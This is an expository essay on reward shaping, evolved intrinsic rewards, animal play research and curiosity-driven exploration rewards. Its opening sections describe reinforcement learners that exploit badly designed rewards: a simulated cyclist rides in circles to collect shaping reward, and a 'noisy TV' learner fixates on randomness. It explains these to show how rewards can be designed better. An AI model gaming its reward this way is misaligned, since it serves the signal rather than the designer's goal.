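Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to help a learner reach a distant goal sooner. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards on the half of each lap that led towards the target and lost nothing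 on the other half.

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a numerical example of this problem. Four places lie in a row before a goal. Each move between places gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal from the fourth place gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first place is therefore worth −3 + 100, or 97. If each forward move between places earns an extra 3, the direct route is worth 106, but moving forwards and back again earns (−1 + 3) − 1, or 1. After 107 such round trips, the learner has earned more than the direct route would have given, and it can continue indefinitely.

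Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the learner only for changes in potential:

shaping reward = (discount factor) × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Suppose the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forwards between places still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. The round trip totals (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3), or −2, the same as before the designer added anything. Every route from the first place to the goal gains the same extra 9, so the shortest is still the best.

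The discount factor in the formula ensures that the rewards around a loop still cancel when later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a move from potential 0 to potential 3 earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the move back earns −3. The move back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to 0.9 × −3 = −2.7, and the total is zero.

The general proof works because potential-based shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, the potential of that situation, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward might change the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge of how the environment works. An unbalanced reward can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the extra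 3 would do no damage if the learner could never move back.

The ideal potential is the true value of each situation. The shaped reward then equals the prediction error from the wrestling example, so the learner finds out at once whether a move has improved its prospects. Dabney and Barto tried this in a simple maze, and it worked very well. When they used the values directly as rewards, the learner did worse than with rewards chosen at random, because it found a loop of high-value squares and stayed there instead of going to the goal. A designer should therefore reward improvement in the learner's position rather than the position itself.

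### Why evolved rewards need not be balanced

A signal of 1 for every wrestling bout is not potential-based, because nothing takes the reward back when the bout ends. The same is true of the reward for opening boxes. A learner can open a box, wait for it to close and open it again, gaining a little reward each time. This loop is a bug by the standards of the bicycle experiment, but it makes the learner practise during the 10,000 steps without food.

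A balanced reward would have helped much less there. Singh and colleagues explain that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with better initial values, which experience eventually overwrites. A learner that initially placed a high value on opening boxes would open many of them, find nothing and lose interest, possibly long before the food came. A temporary boost would have helped the bird in the corridors even less, because the bird had to keep exploring for as long as it lived.

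Shaping theory guarantees that the best possible policy stays the same, but few animals live long enough to learn that policy. Selection acts on what an animal achieves over its whole life, including the early period when it is still unskilled. A reward could therefore be the best one for a wolf that lives eight years, even if it would mislead a wolf with unlimited time to learn.

Engineers often make the same trade. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robots trained by reinforcement learning have used direct shaping rewards with no guarantee about the final policy. The risk is greater for someone who sets such rewards by hand. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice, since their unbalanced rewards worked only after a search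 had tested tens of thousands of candidates over whole lifetimes.

### Letting selection set the rewards

In the boxes experiment, the computer tried each candidate reward in turn and picked the best one, so no rewards evolved. Other programmers have let rewards mutate and spread. Such a simulation can show that selection is able to produce a reward for company, say, or a fear of predators, but not that it did so in wolves. The programmer decides what the genome can reward, how the young learn and what kills them, and real ancestors may have faced different conditions. Even if the simulated behaviour matched that of real animals perfectly, the animals' rewards could have evolved in a different way.

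Ackley and Littman published an early simulation of this type in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, it evolved secondary reward functions directly. Its agents therefore inherited the kind of judgement that Marblestone leaves to be learned from experience, such as "a play bow is a good sign".

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved social rewards for agents that played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a greedy group soon strips the field. Each agent's reward was the apples it collected, minus any fines, plus the output of a small neural network whose inputs were the recent rewards of all five players. The network's weights evolved, so selection could make another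 player's success add to an agent's reward or subtract from it.

Without the extra reward, groups ended up scoring a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own evolving reward network made no difference in Cleanup and only a moderate difference in Harvest, because selection favoured selfish networks. Cooperation appeared when either the program grouped cooperative agents with each other, or all five players in a game used the same reward network and that network's fitness was the whole group's score.

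The social reward therefore evolved only when its benefits went mostly to others that also had it. A wolf pack partly meets that condition, since its members are often relatives, but Wang and colleagues did not simulate kinship. Their agents also inherited learned skills, which wolves cannot do, and could see one another's rewards perfectly. The shared networks evolved separately from the agents that used them. Wang and colleagues suggest a cultural norm as one human counterpart, which seems a better comparison than a gene.

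### Prey that evolved a liking for predators

A simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, is closer to the biology. It has no fitness function. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators move around a walled square. Prey eat food items, predators eat prey, and both use up energy. An animal with enough energy is likely to reproduce. Animals die if they run out of energy, and some die of old age.

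A newborn inherits four numbers from its single parent, with small random changes. These are the weights in its reward function:

reward = food weight × items eaten
\+ 0.01 × movement weight × effort
\+ 0.1 × prey weight × nearness of the closest prey
\+ 0.1 × predator weight × nearness of the closest predator

Effort is the force of the animal's movement as a fraction of the maximum. Nearness runs from 0, when nothing is in sensor range, to 1 on contact. For prey, a negative weight on predators works as fear because it makes seeing one punishing, and a positive weight on other prey works as a social reward. Newborns inherit no policy, so each starts with a randomly connected neural network and must learn from its own rewards how to move, eat and escape. All four weights were close to zero in the first generation.

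Kanagawa and Doya ran the main version five times for 10.24 million steps, which gave the prey 473 to 501 generations. Both species evolved a reward for eating in every run, and prey also evolved a reward for moving. Most prey came to fear predators in three runs, but in the other two, most evolved a reward for seeing them. Those two runs also produced a strong social reward.

The researchers suggest that living in groups had made individual fear unnecessary. One of the fearful runs offers some support. About halfway through, its prey split into two lineages. One was mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. Both survived for millions of steps, although the fearful lineage had become the larger by the end. Safety in groups would explain why fear faded, but not why prey were drawn to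 predators rather than indifferent to them.

The same rules produced both outcomes, and only the random numbers differed. Inferring an animal's innate rewards from its way of life is therefore risky, because two species could have solved the same problem with opposite rewards.

The rewards that evolved also depended on the world. When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved both more fear and more attraction to each other. When food was scarce, more of the prey evolved a dislike of being near each other, presumably because neighbours compete for food. The large-mouthed predators tended to evolve a negative weight for eating. This may have protected their food supply, since in one excluded run, greedy predators ate most of the prey and then died out. Kanagawa and Doya left out most runs in which a species went extinct, including 8 of the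 13 runs with plentiful food, so their comparisons mostly describe worlds where both predators and prey survived.

A last experiment replaced the predators with pits that never moved. An animal that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, about a third to a half of what it needed to reproduce. Two of seven runs ended in extinction. In the other five, the animals evolved to like pits rather than fear them. Food had piled up around the pits, so an animal that approached them ate well if it didn't fall in. Some animals survived three or four falls.

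Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. But their comparison of predators with pits can't isolate hunting, because the pits were also less deadly, never grew in number and had food around them. The reward function also had no term for lost energy, so a simulated animal that fell into a pit lost energy but received no pain signal. A real animal that survived a fall could learn from the pain. Adding a pain signal to the simulation would show whether the simulated animals could learn to avoid the edge while still liking the food near the pits.

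## Testing whether play trains adult skills

Singh and colleagues could show that a reward for opening boxes helped a learner later, because they could rerun the same simulated learner's life with a different reward. Biologists cannot rerun an animal's life, so they have to study how hard animals try to play, what their brains do during play, and what happens to animals that cannot play.

The philosopher Karl Groos gave the practice hypothesis its classic form in *The Play of Animals* (1896). He thought that young animals are born with unfinished instincts, and that play exercises these instincts before the animals need them. Byrnes takes much the same view in his essay *A Theory of Laughter* (posted in 2023, revised in December 2024). A squirrel that spends hours play-fighting and play-chasing will presumably fight and chase better as an adult.

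If evolution produced a reward for practicing adult skills through play, then animals must find play rewarding, the reward must be innate, and play must improve some later skill. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a pup might enjoy wrestling only because it associates its littermates with warmth and milk, in which case the reward would be learned.

### What counts as play

Most researchers use a definition by the ethologist Gordon Burghardt. It has five criteria, which Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025), in *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, list roughly as follows:

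1. The behaviour has no immediate function.
2. It is rewarding or pleasurable.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing.
4. The animal repeats it, though not rigidly, during at least part of its development.
5. It starts mainly when the animal is healthy and free of stress.

The second criterion assumes that play is rewarding, which is one of the claims in dispute, so the definition can't be used as evidence for it. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (Kunz, Falkner and colleagues, 2024) uses another of Burghardt's wordings, which leaves out reward and calls play only "seemingly non-functional".

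Play can be social, or it can involve objects or just movement. The mix varies a lot between species. According to figures that Kunz and colleagues cite, wild orangutans that are still nursing spend about 15 to 45 per cent of their time on solitary play and only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent on social play. Most experiments, however, are on rough-and-tumble play in rats.

In that kind of play, one rat tries to nuzzle the nape of another's neck, and the other twists away, rolls onto its back or counterattacks. In a serious fight, rats bite the flanks and rump instead, according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* (Pellis, Pellis and colleagues, 2022). A playing rat is therefore not practicing the attack it would use in a serious fight, but it could still be learning balance, timing or how to read an opponent.

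Some play resembles adult behavior more closely. *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal* (Wilson, 2024) describes young seals leaning their heads over each other's backs in play, as adults do in courtship. But resemblance alone can't show that play improves the adult behavior.

### Whether rats find play rewarding

Rats will work for a chance to play. Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren (2024), in *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, trained young males to press a lever that opened a door to another rat for one minute. The first opening took one press, and later ones took two, four, six, nine and so on. The rats pressed this lever more than another lever that did nothing. Rats also come to prefer places where they have played, as St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025) note in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*.

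An open door gives a rat company as well as play, and rats find company rewarding even through a barrier. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) helped to separate the two rewards in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*. They kept some young rats alone for a week and others separated from a sibling by a perforated barrier. Each rat then had ten minutes with a new partner. Males that had been behind the barrier made 28.6 playful attacks on average, almost as many as the 31.9 made by males that had been alone. So a week of company without wrestling apparently did little to satisfy their appetite for play. For females the figures were 12.7 and 29.0, which suggests that company was a better substitute for them, but the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

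In groups, some rats also leave nearby companions and cross the enclosure to play with a particular partner, according to Pellis and colleagues. Drugs that alter dopamine signalling change how hard a rat will work to reach a playmate. These findings make a good case that rats find play itself rewarding.

### Whether the reward is innate

Rats start to play at about 17 days old and have the full set of moves about ten days later, and how they are reared seems to make little difference to this timetable. According to Pellis and colleagues, rats also don't need a cortex to develop the full set of moves or to show the usual rise and fall of play with age. But rats with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, lose the ability to adjust their play to their partner.

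Byrnes's theory would predict this, since the cortex is not part of his steering subsystem, but it isn't proof. A rat without a cortex still has the rest of the learning subsystem, which could store a learned liking for play. The moves could also be innate while the reward is learned.

More direct evidence comes from tickling. When a person tickles a rat to imitate rough-and-tumble play, the rat makes calls at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. In *Crying With Laughter* (2021), Bombail, Brown and colleagues take these calls as a sign of enjoyment. In 2023, Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues reported that neurons in the lateral columns of the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, responded strongly to both play and tickling in young rats, and that switching those columns off disrupted both. The hypothalamus seems to matter too. *Rat tickling*, a 2017 review, cites an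 experiment in which damage to the parvafox nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, reduced the rats' calls and approach behaviour.

Both regions are also active in people during tickling, according to *When laughter arrests speech* (2022). But most human brain-scan studies of tickling were designed to study laughter, and *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (2025) concludes that very little is known about how tickling works in the brain. The experiments link play and its calls to the brain regions Byrnes would expect, but they have not found the cells that turn a bout of wrestling into a reward signal.

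Genes affect how much animals play. Oscarsson and colleagues compared chicks from two lines of red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, bred over 14 generations for high or low fear of humans. The tamer chicks showed more play-like behaviour overall, though less of the social kind. Achterberg and colleagues found that rats lacking the gene neurexin1α played more and would press a lever more times for a chance to play. Natural selection could therefore have adjusted a play drive, although the tamer chicks may have played more simply because they were less stressed.

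### What might trigger the play drive

If the reward is innate, the genome has to specify what sets it off. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes that a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem checks for three things at once:

- some evidence that the stakes are high, from the kinds of signals that raise the heart rate
- stronger evidence that the stakes are low, from the kinds of signals that calm the body
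- evidence that the situation is social.

When all three are present, the animal gives play signals, such as a dog's play bow or a human laugh, and feels more energetic and less worried. An earlier version of the rule called the first two conditions "danger" and "safe". In the comments on *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes agreed that "physiological arousal" might have been a better term than "danger", because new lovers giggle even when they aren't in danger.

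The rule would suit a practice drive well because rewarding alarm and safety together favors situations that feel like emergencies but carry little risk, without requiring a concept of a fight. Rewarding alarm alone would draw a wolf pup into real fights, while rewarding only safety would lead it to lie in the sun.

Byrnes uses it to explain several facts about tickling. The most ticklish places tend to be vulnerable ones, such as the front of the neck, where an unexpected touch is most alarming. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. When tickling becomes too intense, the alarm overwhelms the feeling of safety and the fun stops.

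Some findings in rats fit the rule. Rats make fewer calls than usual when tickled an hour after the stress of being restrained, but the normal number when tickled 23 hours afterwards. In the experiment by Gloveli and colleagues, the neurons that responded to play became less active when the setting made the rats anxious. But nearly every theory of play predicts that frightened animals will stop playing. Byrnes's more distinctive prediction is that perfectly calm animals won't play either. An experimenter could test it by raising the animals' alarm in small steps while keeping their companions and surroundings the same. If Byrnes is right, play should first increase and then collapse.

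So far the proposal is mostly a good guess. Byrnes reached it by introspection, cannot say which neurons are involved, and jokes that readers may accuse him of special pleading when he explains away exceptions. Its third condition also excludes solitary play, so some other drive would have to explain why an orangutan spends hours alone swinging and pulling leaves off twigs.

### How a deprivation experiment works

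To find out whether play trains a skill, experimenters stop young animals from playing at the age when they play most, then return them to normal company and test them as adults. Rats play most in their fourth and fifth weeks, and much less after puberty. If play trains a skill, the deprived rats should be worse at that skill than rats that grew up together.

The simplest way to stop a rat playing is to house it alone, and most experimenters have done this. Marquardt and colleagues point out that isolation also removes all other social contact and is stressful in itself. Many of the rats stayed alone until the day of the test, so their behaviour may have reflected being lonely at the time more than anything they missed when young. Most of these studies used only one sex, usually males.

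In *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats* (2015), isolation impaired rats' social behaviour if it began after weaning but not if it began after adolescence. This fits the idea that young rats need something from each other at a particular age. But the impaired rats recovered once they had company again, so they could make up later for whatever they had missed.

A better control removes play but keeps social contact. Adult rats do not play with juveniles, so researchers can prevent play by housing a young rat with adults. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* (2015) describes an experiment by Bell and colleagues that compared rats raised with one or three siblings and rats raised with one or three adults. Other researchers divide the cage with a barrier, or house rats apart and let them play for a short time each day.

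### Rats behind a barrier

Marquardt and colleagues divided cages with a clear plastic sheet that had 98 holes, each 1.5 cm wide. Two sibling rats could see, hear, smell and to some extent touch each other through it, but they could not wrestle. Other rats lived entirely alone, and controls lived in ordinary pairs. The separation lasted from day 26 to day 40 in one version and from day 21 to day 45 in the other. All the rats then lived in normal company until testing. Most groups had about 8 to 15 rats.

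The effects appeared mainly in males:

| Adult behaviour of barrier males | After the shorter separation | After the longer separation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mounts with a receptive female | No clear difference from controls | Lower |
| Mounts and other copulatory acts per minute | Lower | No clear difference |
| Share that ejaculated in at least one of two tests | Close to the usual 90 per cent | About 60 per cent |
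| Time spent near an unfamiliar rat | Higher | No difference |
| Aggressive acts towards an intruder | Not tested | Higher, but just short of statistical significance |

Females showed no change in sexual behaviour after either separation. Neither sex showed any effect on anxiety, memory for objects or recognition of other rats.

Males separated from a sibling by a barrier could still see, hear and smell it, but they had sexual deficits similar to those of fully isolated males. This makes loneliness a less likely cause of the deficits and a lack of physical contact a more likely one. The barrier design improves on older experiments, but it also prevented huddling and grooming, so play was not the only contact the males lost.

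It also isn't clear that the males lacked a skill. They could have mounted less often because they had less drive or less competence, although the barrier males' preference for females over males was no different from the controls'. The 60 per cent figure is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared each group with the usual 90 per cent for male rats rather than directly with their own controls. Mostly different measures changed after the shorter and longer separations, and with so many tests, a few differences would appear by chance. The fall in male sexual behaviour is the most believable result, since some measure of it changed after both separations.

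A smaller experiment tested rats that were still living behind the barrier. Each had to open a door to free a sibling from a box where cold water dripped on it. Rats without play took longer than the controls over the first six days, but were as fast over the next six. Each group had only four or five rats, so this is slight evidence that play speeds up learning. It is also an example of animals reaching the same skill without play.

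### A similar experiment with few effects

Achterberg and colleagues used nearly the same barrier from day 21 to day 42, in both normal rats and rats without the neurexin1α gene. They expected the loss of play to worsen the effects of the missing gene. It mostly didn't, and it had little effect on the normal rats either.

At seven weeks old, rats raised behind the barrier played and explored each other as much as controls did. At eleven weeks, they spent more time than controls sniffing and grooming other rats in general and less time sniffing the anogenital area, but they pounced, pinned, boxed and kicked at about the same rate. Given a choice between a caged stranger and an empty cage, they spent a slightly smaller share of their time near the stranger than controls did. Marquardt and colleagues had found the opposite in males after a shorter separation.

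Growing up without play had one large effect. It nearly eliminated same-sex mounting, which was otherwise common among rats without the gene. Most of the drop was in females, whose average fell from 5.75 mounts to zero, while the male average fell from 3.33 to 2.60. In the other experiment, however, only males had been affected.

This experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the adult groups had only four to seven pairs. It also didn't test males with receptive females, so it doesn't contradict the main finding of Marquardt and colleagues. Achterberg and colleagues suggest that their tests were too safe, since play-deprived rats in earlier studies had trouble mainly when they met an aggressive rat and needed the right signals to manage the conflict. This explanation is reasonable, but it needs a new experiment to test it.

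### What an hour of play a day restored

Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues (2022) studied a more general ability in *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*. They deprived young rats of play, returned them to company and tested them as adults on probabilistic reversal learning. In this task, one of two options is rewarded more often than the other, and the two swap after a run of correct choices. To do well, a rat must notice the swap without being misled by an occasional unlucky result.

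The play-deprived rats earned about as many rewards as the controls and achieved more reversals, so they appeared to do slightly better. The evidence for a deficit comes from a computer model of the rats' trial-by-trial choices, which indicated that the deprived rats used a simpler strategy. St John Wallis and colleagues describe this strategy as persisting with a choice instead of responding to feedback, and conclude that the rats were less flexible. A simple strategy might well fail on a harder task, but it didn't worsen the rats' performance on this one.

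Cells in the rats' prefrontal cortex also received weaker inhibitory signals, which normally help to hold a response back. Another group could play for one hour a day during the deprivation period. As adults, these rats performed more like controls, but their inhibitory signals were as weak as those of rats that had never played.

So the weaker signals can't fully explain the change in strategy. An hour of play may have been too little to restore the signals, or they may depend on some other part of social life. The experiment doesn't fully separate play from company, because an hour of play is also an hour with another rat. A comparison group that spent the same hour with a companion that wouldn't play would help separate their effects.

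### Cats, meerkats and bears

The practice hypothesis has less support from studies of animals other than rats. In 1980 the biologist Tim Caro reported that kittens raised with toys were later no better at dealing with live prey than kittens raised without them. This result weakens the hypothesis considerably, because stalking and pouncing on toys closely resemble hunting.

Paul Martin and Caro reviewed the field in 1985 and found no direct evidence that play had important benefits, apart from possible short-term effects in children. They argued that small benefits would be enough to explain play, because it probably takes little energy and carries little risk. This was their reply to the common argument that play must have large benefits because it uses energy and exposes young animals to injury and predators. They also pointed out that animals may be able to learn the same skill in several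 ways. A cat that never played with objects can still learn to hunt by hunting, so play could give a kitten a useful head start that disappears before anyone tests the adult cat.

Lynda Sharpe studied play fighting in wild meerkats in the Kalahari. Meerkats fight over dominance, and dominant animals do most of the breeding, so fighting skill should matter a lot. In 2005 she reported that meerkats that play-fought more often when young were no more likely to win fights as adults. Her related studies found no sign that play reduced aggression or helped animals form partnerships for leaving the group. All of her meerkats had played to some extent, however, so it is still possible that a little play is essential and more adds nothing.

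The best-known evidence from the wild that play does have benefits comes from brown bears. Robert and Johanna Fagen followed cubs on Admiralty Island in Alaska and reported, in 2004 and 2009, that cubs that played more were more likely to survive. The link remained after they allowed for the cubs' physical condition and the supply of salmon.

The study is valuable because it measured survival itself, but it involved few cubs and was not an experiment. Play is one of the first things an animal gives up when it is hungry or unwell, as Kunz and colleagues note, and some wild monkeys play less when food is scarce. A vigorous cub would therefore play more and live longer even if playing did nothing for it. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences in vigour that the observers measured. Even if play did help the cubs, it may have done so in some way other than practice.

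To rule out vigour as the explanation, a researcher would have to make randomly chosen animals play more. Oscarsson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment from their laboratory that came close to this. Chicks that the researchers stimulated to play socially later competed more successfully against other birds. The experiment is one of the few that added play instead of removing it, and so avoided the problem of isolation.

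### Other explanations for play

If play does not train a particular skill, it could still be useful in some other way, or be a side effect of something useful. These are the main possibilities:

| Proposed function | How it would work | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Young animals rehearse actions they will need as adults | Deprived animals are worse at the actions they would have rehearsed and normal at others |
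| Training for the unexpected | Animals put themselves in awkward positions and learn to recover | Deprived animals cope normally in familiar situations and badly in sudden or stressful ones |
| Immediate benefits | Play relieves stress or social tension now | Players do better at the time, and the advantage fades when play stops |
| By-product of exploration | Curiosity leads to play, which has no separate benefit | Play rises and falls with curiosity, and losing play alone does no later harm |

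An immediate benefit competes with practice as an explanation for play only if it improves the animal's fitness in its own right, for example by preventing a fight. St John Wallis and colleagues count pleasure as an immediate benefit, but they suggest that it keeps young animals playing when the fitness benefits are still far off. In that case, pleasure is the intermediate reward and does not belong among the immediate benefits in this table.

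The idea that play trains animals for the unexpected fits the rat evidence better than the idea that play is simple practice. It would explain why rats play with moves they don't use in serious fights, why they often give up a winning position, and why play-deprived rats seem to have most trouble with aggressive strangers. *Opportunities for risk‐taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* (Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues, 2024) adds some support, finding that the chance to take risks during play affected both cognition and prefrontal inhibition in rats of both sexes. But the hypothesis is harder to refute than simple practice. If deprived rats do well on a test, its supporters can always say that the test wasn't surprising enough, so they need to specify in advance which situations should cause trouble.

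Different kinds of play may also have different functions. In *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, Bapat, Kempf and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two possible functions of object play in wild ravens. If ravens play with objects to learn about their surroundings, young birds should play most, mainly alone and with unfamiliar things. If object play has a social function, adults should play too, and other birds should often be involved. The results partly supported both predictions. Object play became less common with age, but 51 per cent of the adults still played at least once, and 116 of 270 object-handling bouts involved another raven. The researchers could not tell whether the adults were investigating something new or using a familiar object to start an interaction.

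## Rewarding exploration without rewarding noise

Rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and animals in other experiments also explored with nothing else to gain. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys learned to take apart mechanical puzzles that held no food, and that two of them kept opening one through a ten-hour session. K. C. Montgomery found in 1954 that rats preferred complex mazes to simple ones.

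At first, psychologists added drives to explore and to manipulate things to Hull's list. Hull's drives work like thermostats. Hunger grows as the body runs short of food, and eating reduces it. As Oudeyer and Kaplan explain in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Robert White objected in 1959 that exploring doesn't correct any shortage in the body. Naming a drive also doesn't specify what should trigger the reward. Berlyne, who had argued that exploration starts too early in life to be a learned reward, proposed that the trigger is a comparison between what an animal senses now and what it has sensed before or expected to sense. A brain can make that comparison at any moment from birth, so the reward is early, frequent and easy to detect.

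### Three rewards for learning about the world

Researchers have turned Berlyne's idea into several formulas. These are simple versions of three of them:

novelty reward = 1 / (number of times the learner has met this situation)

prediction-error reward = size of the gap between what the learner predicted and what happened

learning-progress reward = average earlier error − average recent error, in the same kind of situation

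Suppose a wolf pup finds a log on a slope and a leaf in the wind. The log rolls downhill whenever the pup pushes it. The leaf blows left or right with equal probability, whatever the pup does. The pup's brain predicts each event with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the log will roll downhill or that the leaf will blow left. Both predictions start at 0.5, and each moves halfway towards the result after each event.

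For the log, the predictions are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the errors are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the pup predicts 0.75 for the leaf, the error is 0.25 when the leaf goes left and 0.75 when it goes right, which averages 0.5. Every other prediction gives the same average, so watching the leaf for longer doesn't reduce the average error.

| Encounter | Novelty, log or leaf | Prediction error, log | Prediction error, leaf (average) | Learning progress, log | Learning progress, leaf (average) |
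|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |

A pup rewarded for prediction error would soon stop pushing the log and watch leaves instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching leaves forever at a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 5, while pushing the log forever is worth about 0.9. Machine learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a television showing static would hold such a learner's attention indefinitely.

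Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap. The log can yield a total reward of at most 0.5, the size of the pup's original error, after which the pup does better to find something else it can learn. The reward also resembles the balanced shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, since it depends on a change in the learner's state. If the pup forgot how the log behaved, its error would rise and the reward would turn negative, so it couldn't gain by forgetting and relearning.

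Novelty falls somewhere between the two. In the table, the pup counts the leaf as one situation. If it counted each flutter as a new situation, the reward would stay at 1.

Learning progress is hard to calculate because a robot's prediction error can fall without the robot learning anything. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error falls sharply because the wall is easier to predict. They recommend grouping similar situations and measuring progress only within each group.

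They also describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's method, which compares the error on one event before and after the learner updates its prediction. This can bring back the noise problem. The pup in the example always moves its prediction halfway towards the latest result, so its error on that result always halves, and the leaf would keep yielding an average reward of 0.25 forever. To avoid this, the pup would have to adjust its predictions less as it gained experience. If it predicted the average of everything it had seen, the hundredth flutter would yield only about 0.005.

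### How the rewards compare in simulated worlds

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six such rewards in simulated worlds of 100 places. Some worlds had a room where actions led to random neighbouring places, and others had a room that was easy to fall into from elsewhere. They ran each kind of learner for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each type, and measured how much of the world the learner discovered, how accurately it learned the connections between places and how evenly it visited them.

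Their measure of surprise, which rewards unlikely events, is a form of prediction error. Learners that sought surprise were good at discovering places, but in worlds with a random room they tended to stay in that room after they had learned enough about it. Learners rewarded for information gain, the size of the change in their model of the world, did not have this problem. Information gain, a close relative of learning progress, was generally the best reward for discovering places and learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting everywhere evenly.

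The ranking depended on the world. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovery when the places formed a line, but among the worst when they formed a branching tree. Novelty-seekers sometimes took a known route to a rarely visited place instead of trying a new action, so they missed whole branches. An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures across 135 types of world. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of world the learner will face could reasonably start with that mix. However, these learners kept exact counts of every action they had tried, which would be much harder in a large world.

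### What animals and people follow

Many animals seek novelty, and researchers have begun to find the circuits involved. In 2021 Mehran Ahmadlou, Alexander Heimel and colleagues reported that switching on certain neurons in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, made mice investigate things for longer and more closely. In 2022 Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues trained monkeys to look at a familiar object to see a new one. Many zona incerta neurons became active when a new object was coming, and inactivating the region reduced novelty-seeking. The predictions of novelty came largely from the temporal cortex, which stores what the monkey has seen before. This would fit Byrnes's theory, in which an innate drive can use signals from learned predictors.

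The role of dopamine is less clear. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes write in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* that information can activate dopamine circuits even when it brings no other reward. Unfamiliar smells that predict nothing also trigger dopamine release in mice. But when Ogasawara and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys, many of the neurons did not seem to control the search for new objects. Animals often avoid unfamiliar things, so a novelty reward has to compete with fear.

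These experiments can't easily separate the three rewards, because a new object is usually unfamiliar and hard to predict, and people can also learn about it. To separate them, an experimenter needs something that stays unpredictable however long people study it.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants saw one image at a time and picked one of three disks, which took them to another image. Six images formed a path to a prize, and two more were traps that led back to the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 images. In that region, two disks led to another of the 50 images at random, and the third led back to the path.

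Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had arranged for each person to keep reaching the same one. The results cover 57 people. Before finding the first prize, participants learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more of their time in the random region.

People who found the 2-franc prize kept searching longest, which makes sense because they knew that better prizes existed. But their searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds, although someone seeking information gain should have lost interest after learning that the region was random. Some people still wandered into the region after finding the 4-franc prize, when there was nothing better to find. Getting lost doesn't fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last image before the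 prize.

A model based on novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than models based on surprise or information gain. This is good evidence that people do not simply follow learning progress when they search for something. But the random region held 50 of the 61 images, so each one stayed fairly rare, and novelty-seeking agents handle this kind of noise worst. The 2-franc group could also reasonably have suspected that the random region hid a better prize.

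Learning progress has more support in experiments where people choose what to learn. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among activities that included one they could not learn. The models that best predicted their choices included learning progress, although people also used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) examined learning progress and novelty together and found that both played a role. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people can also foresee progress from what they know about a task, before their performance improves.

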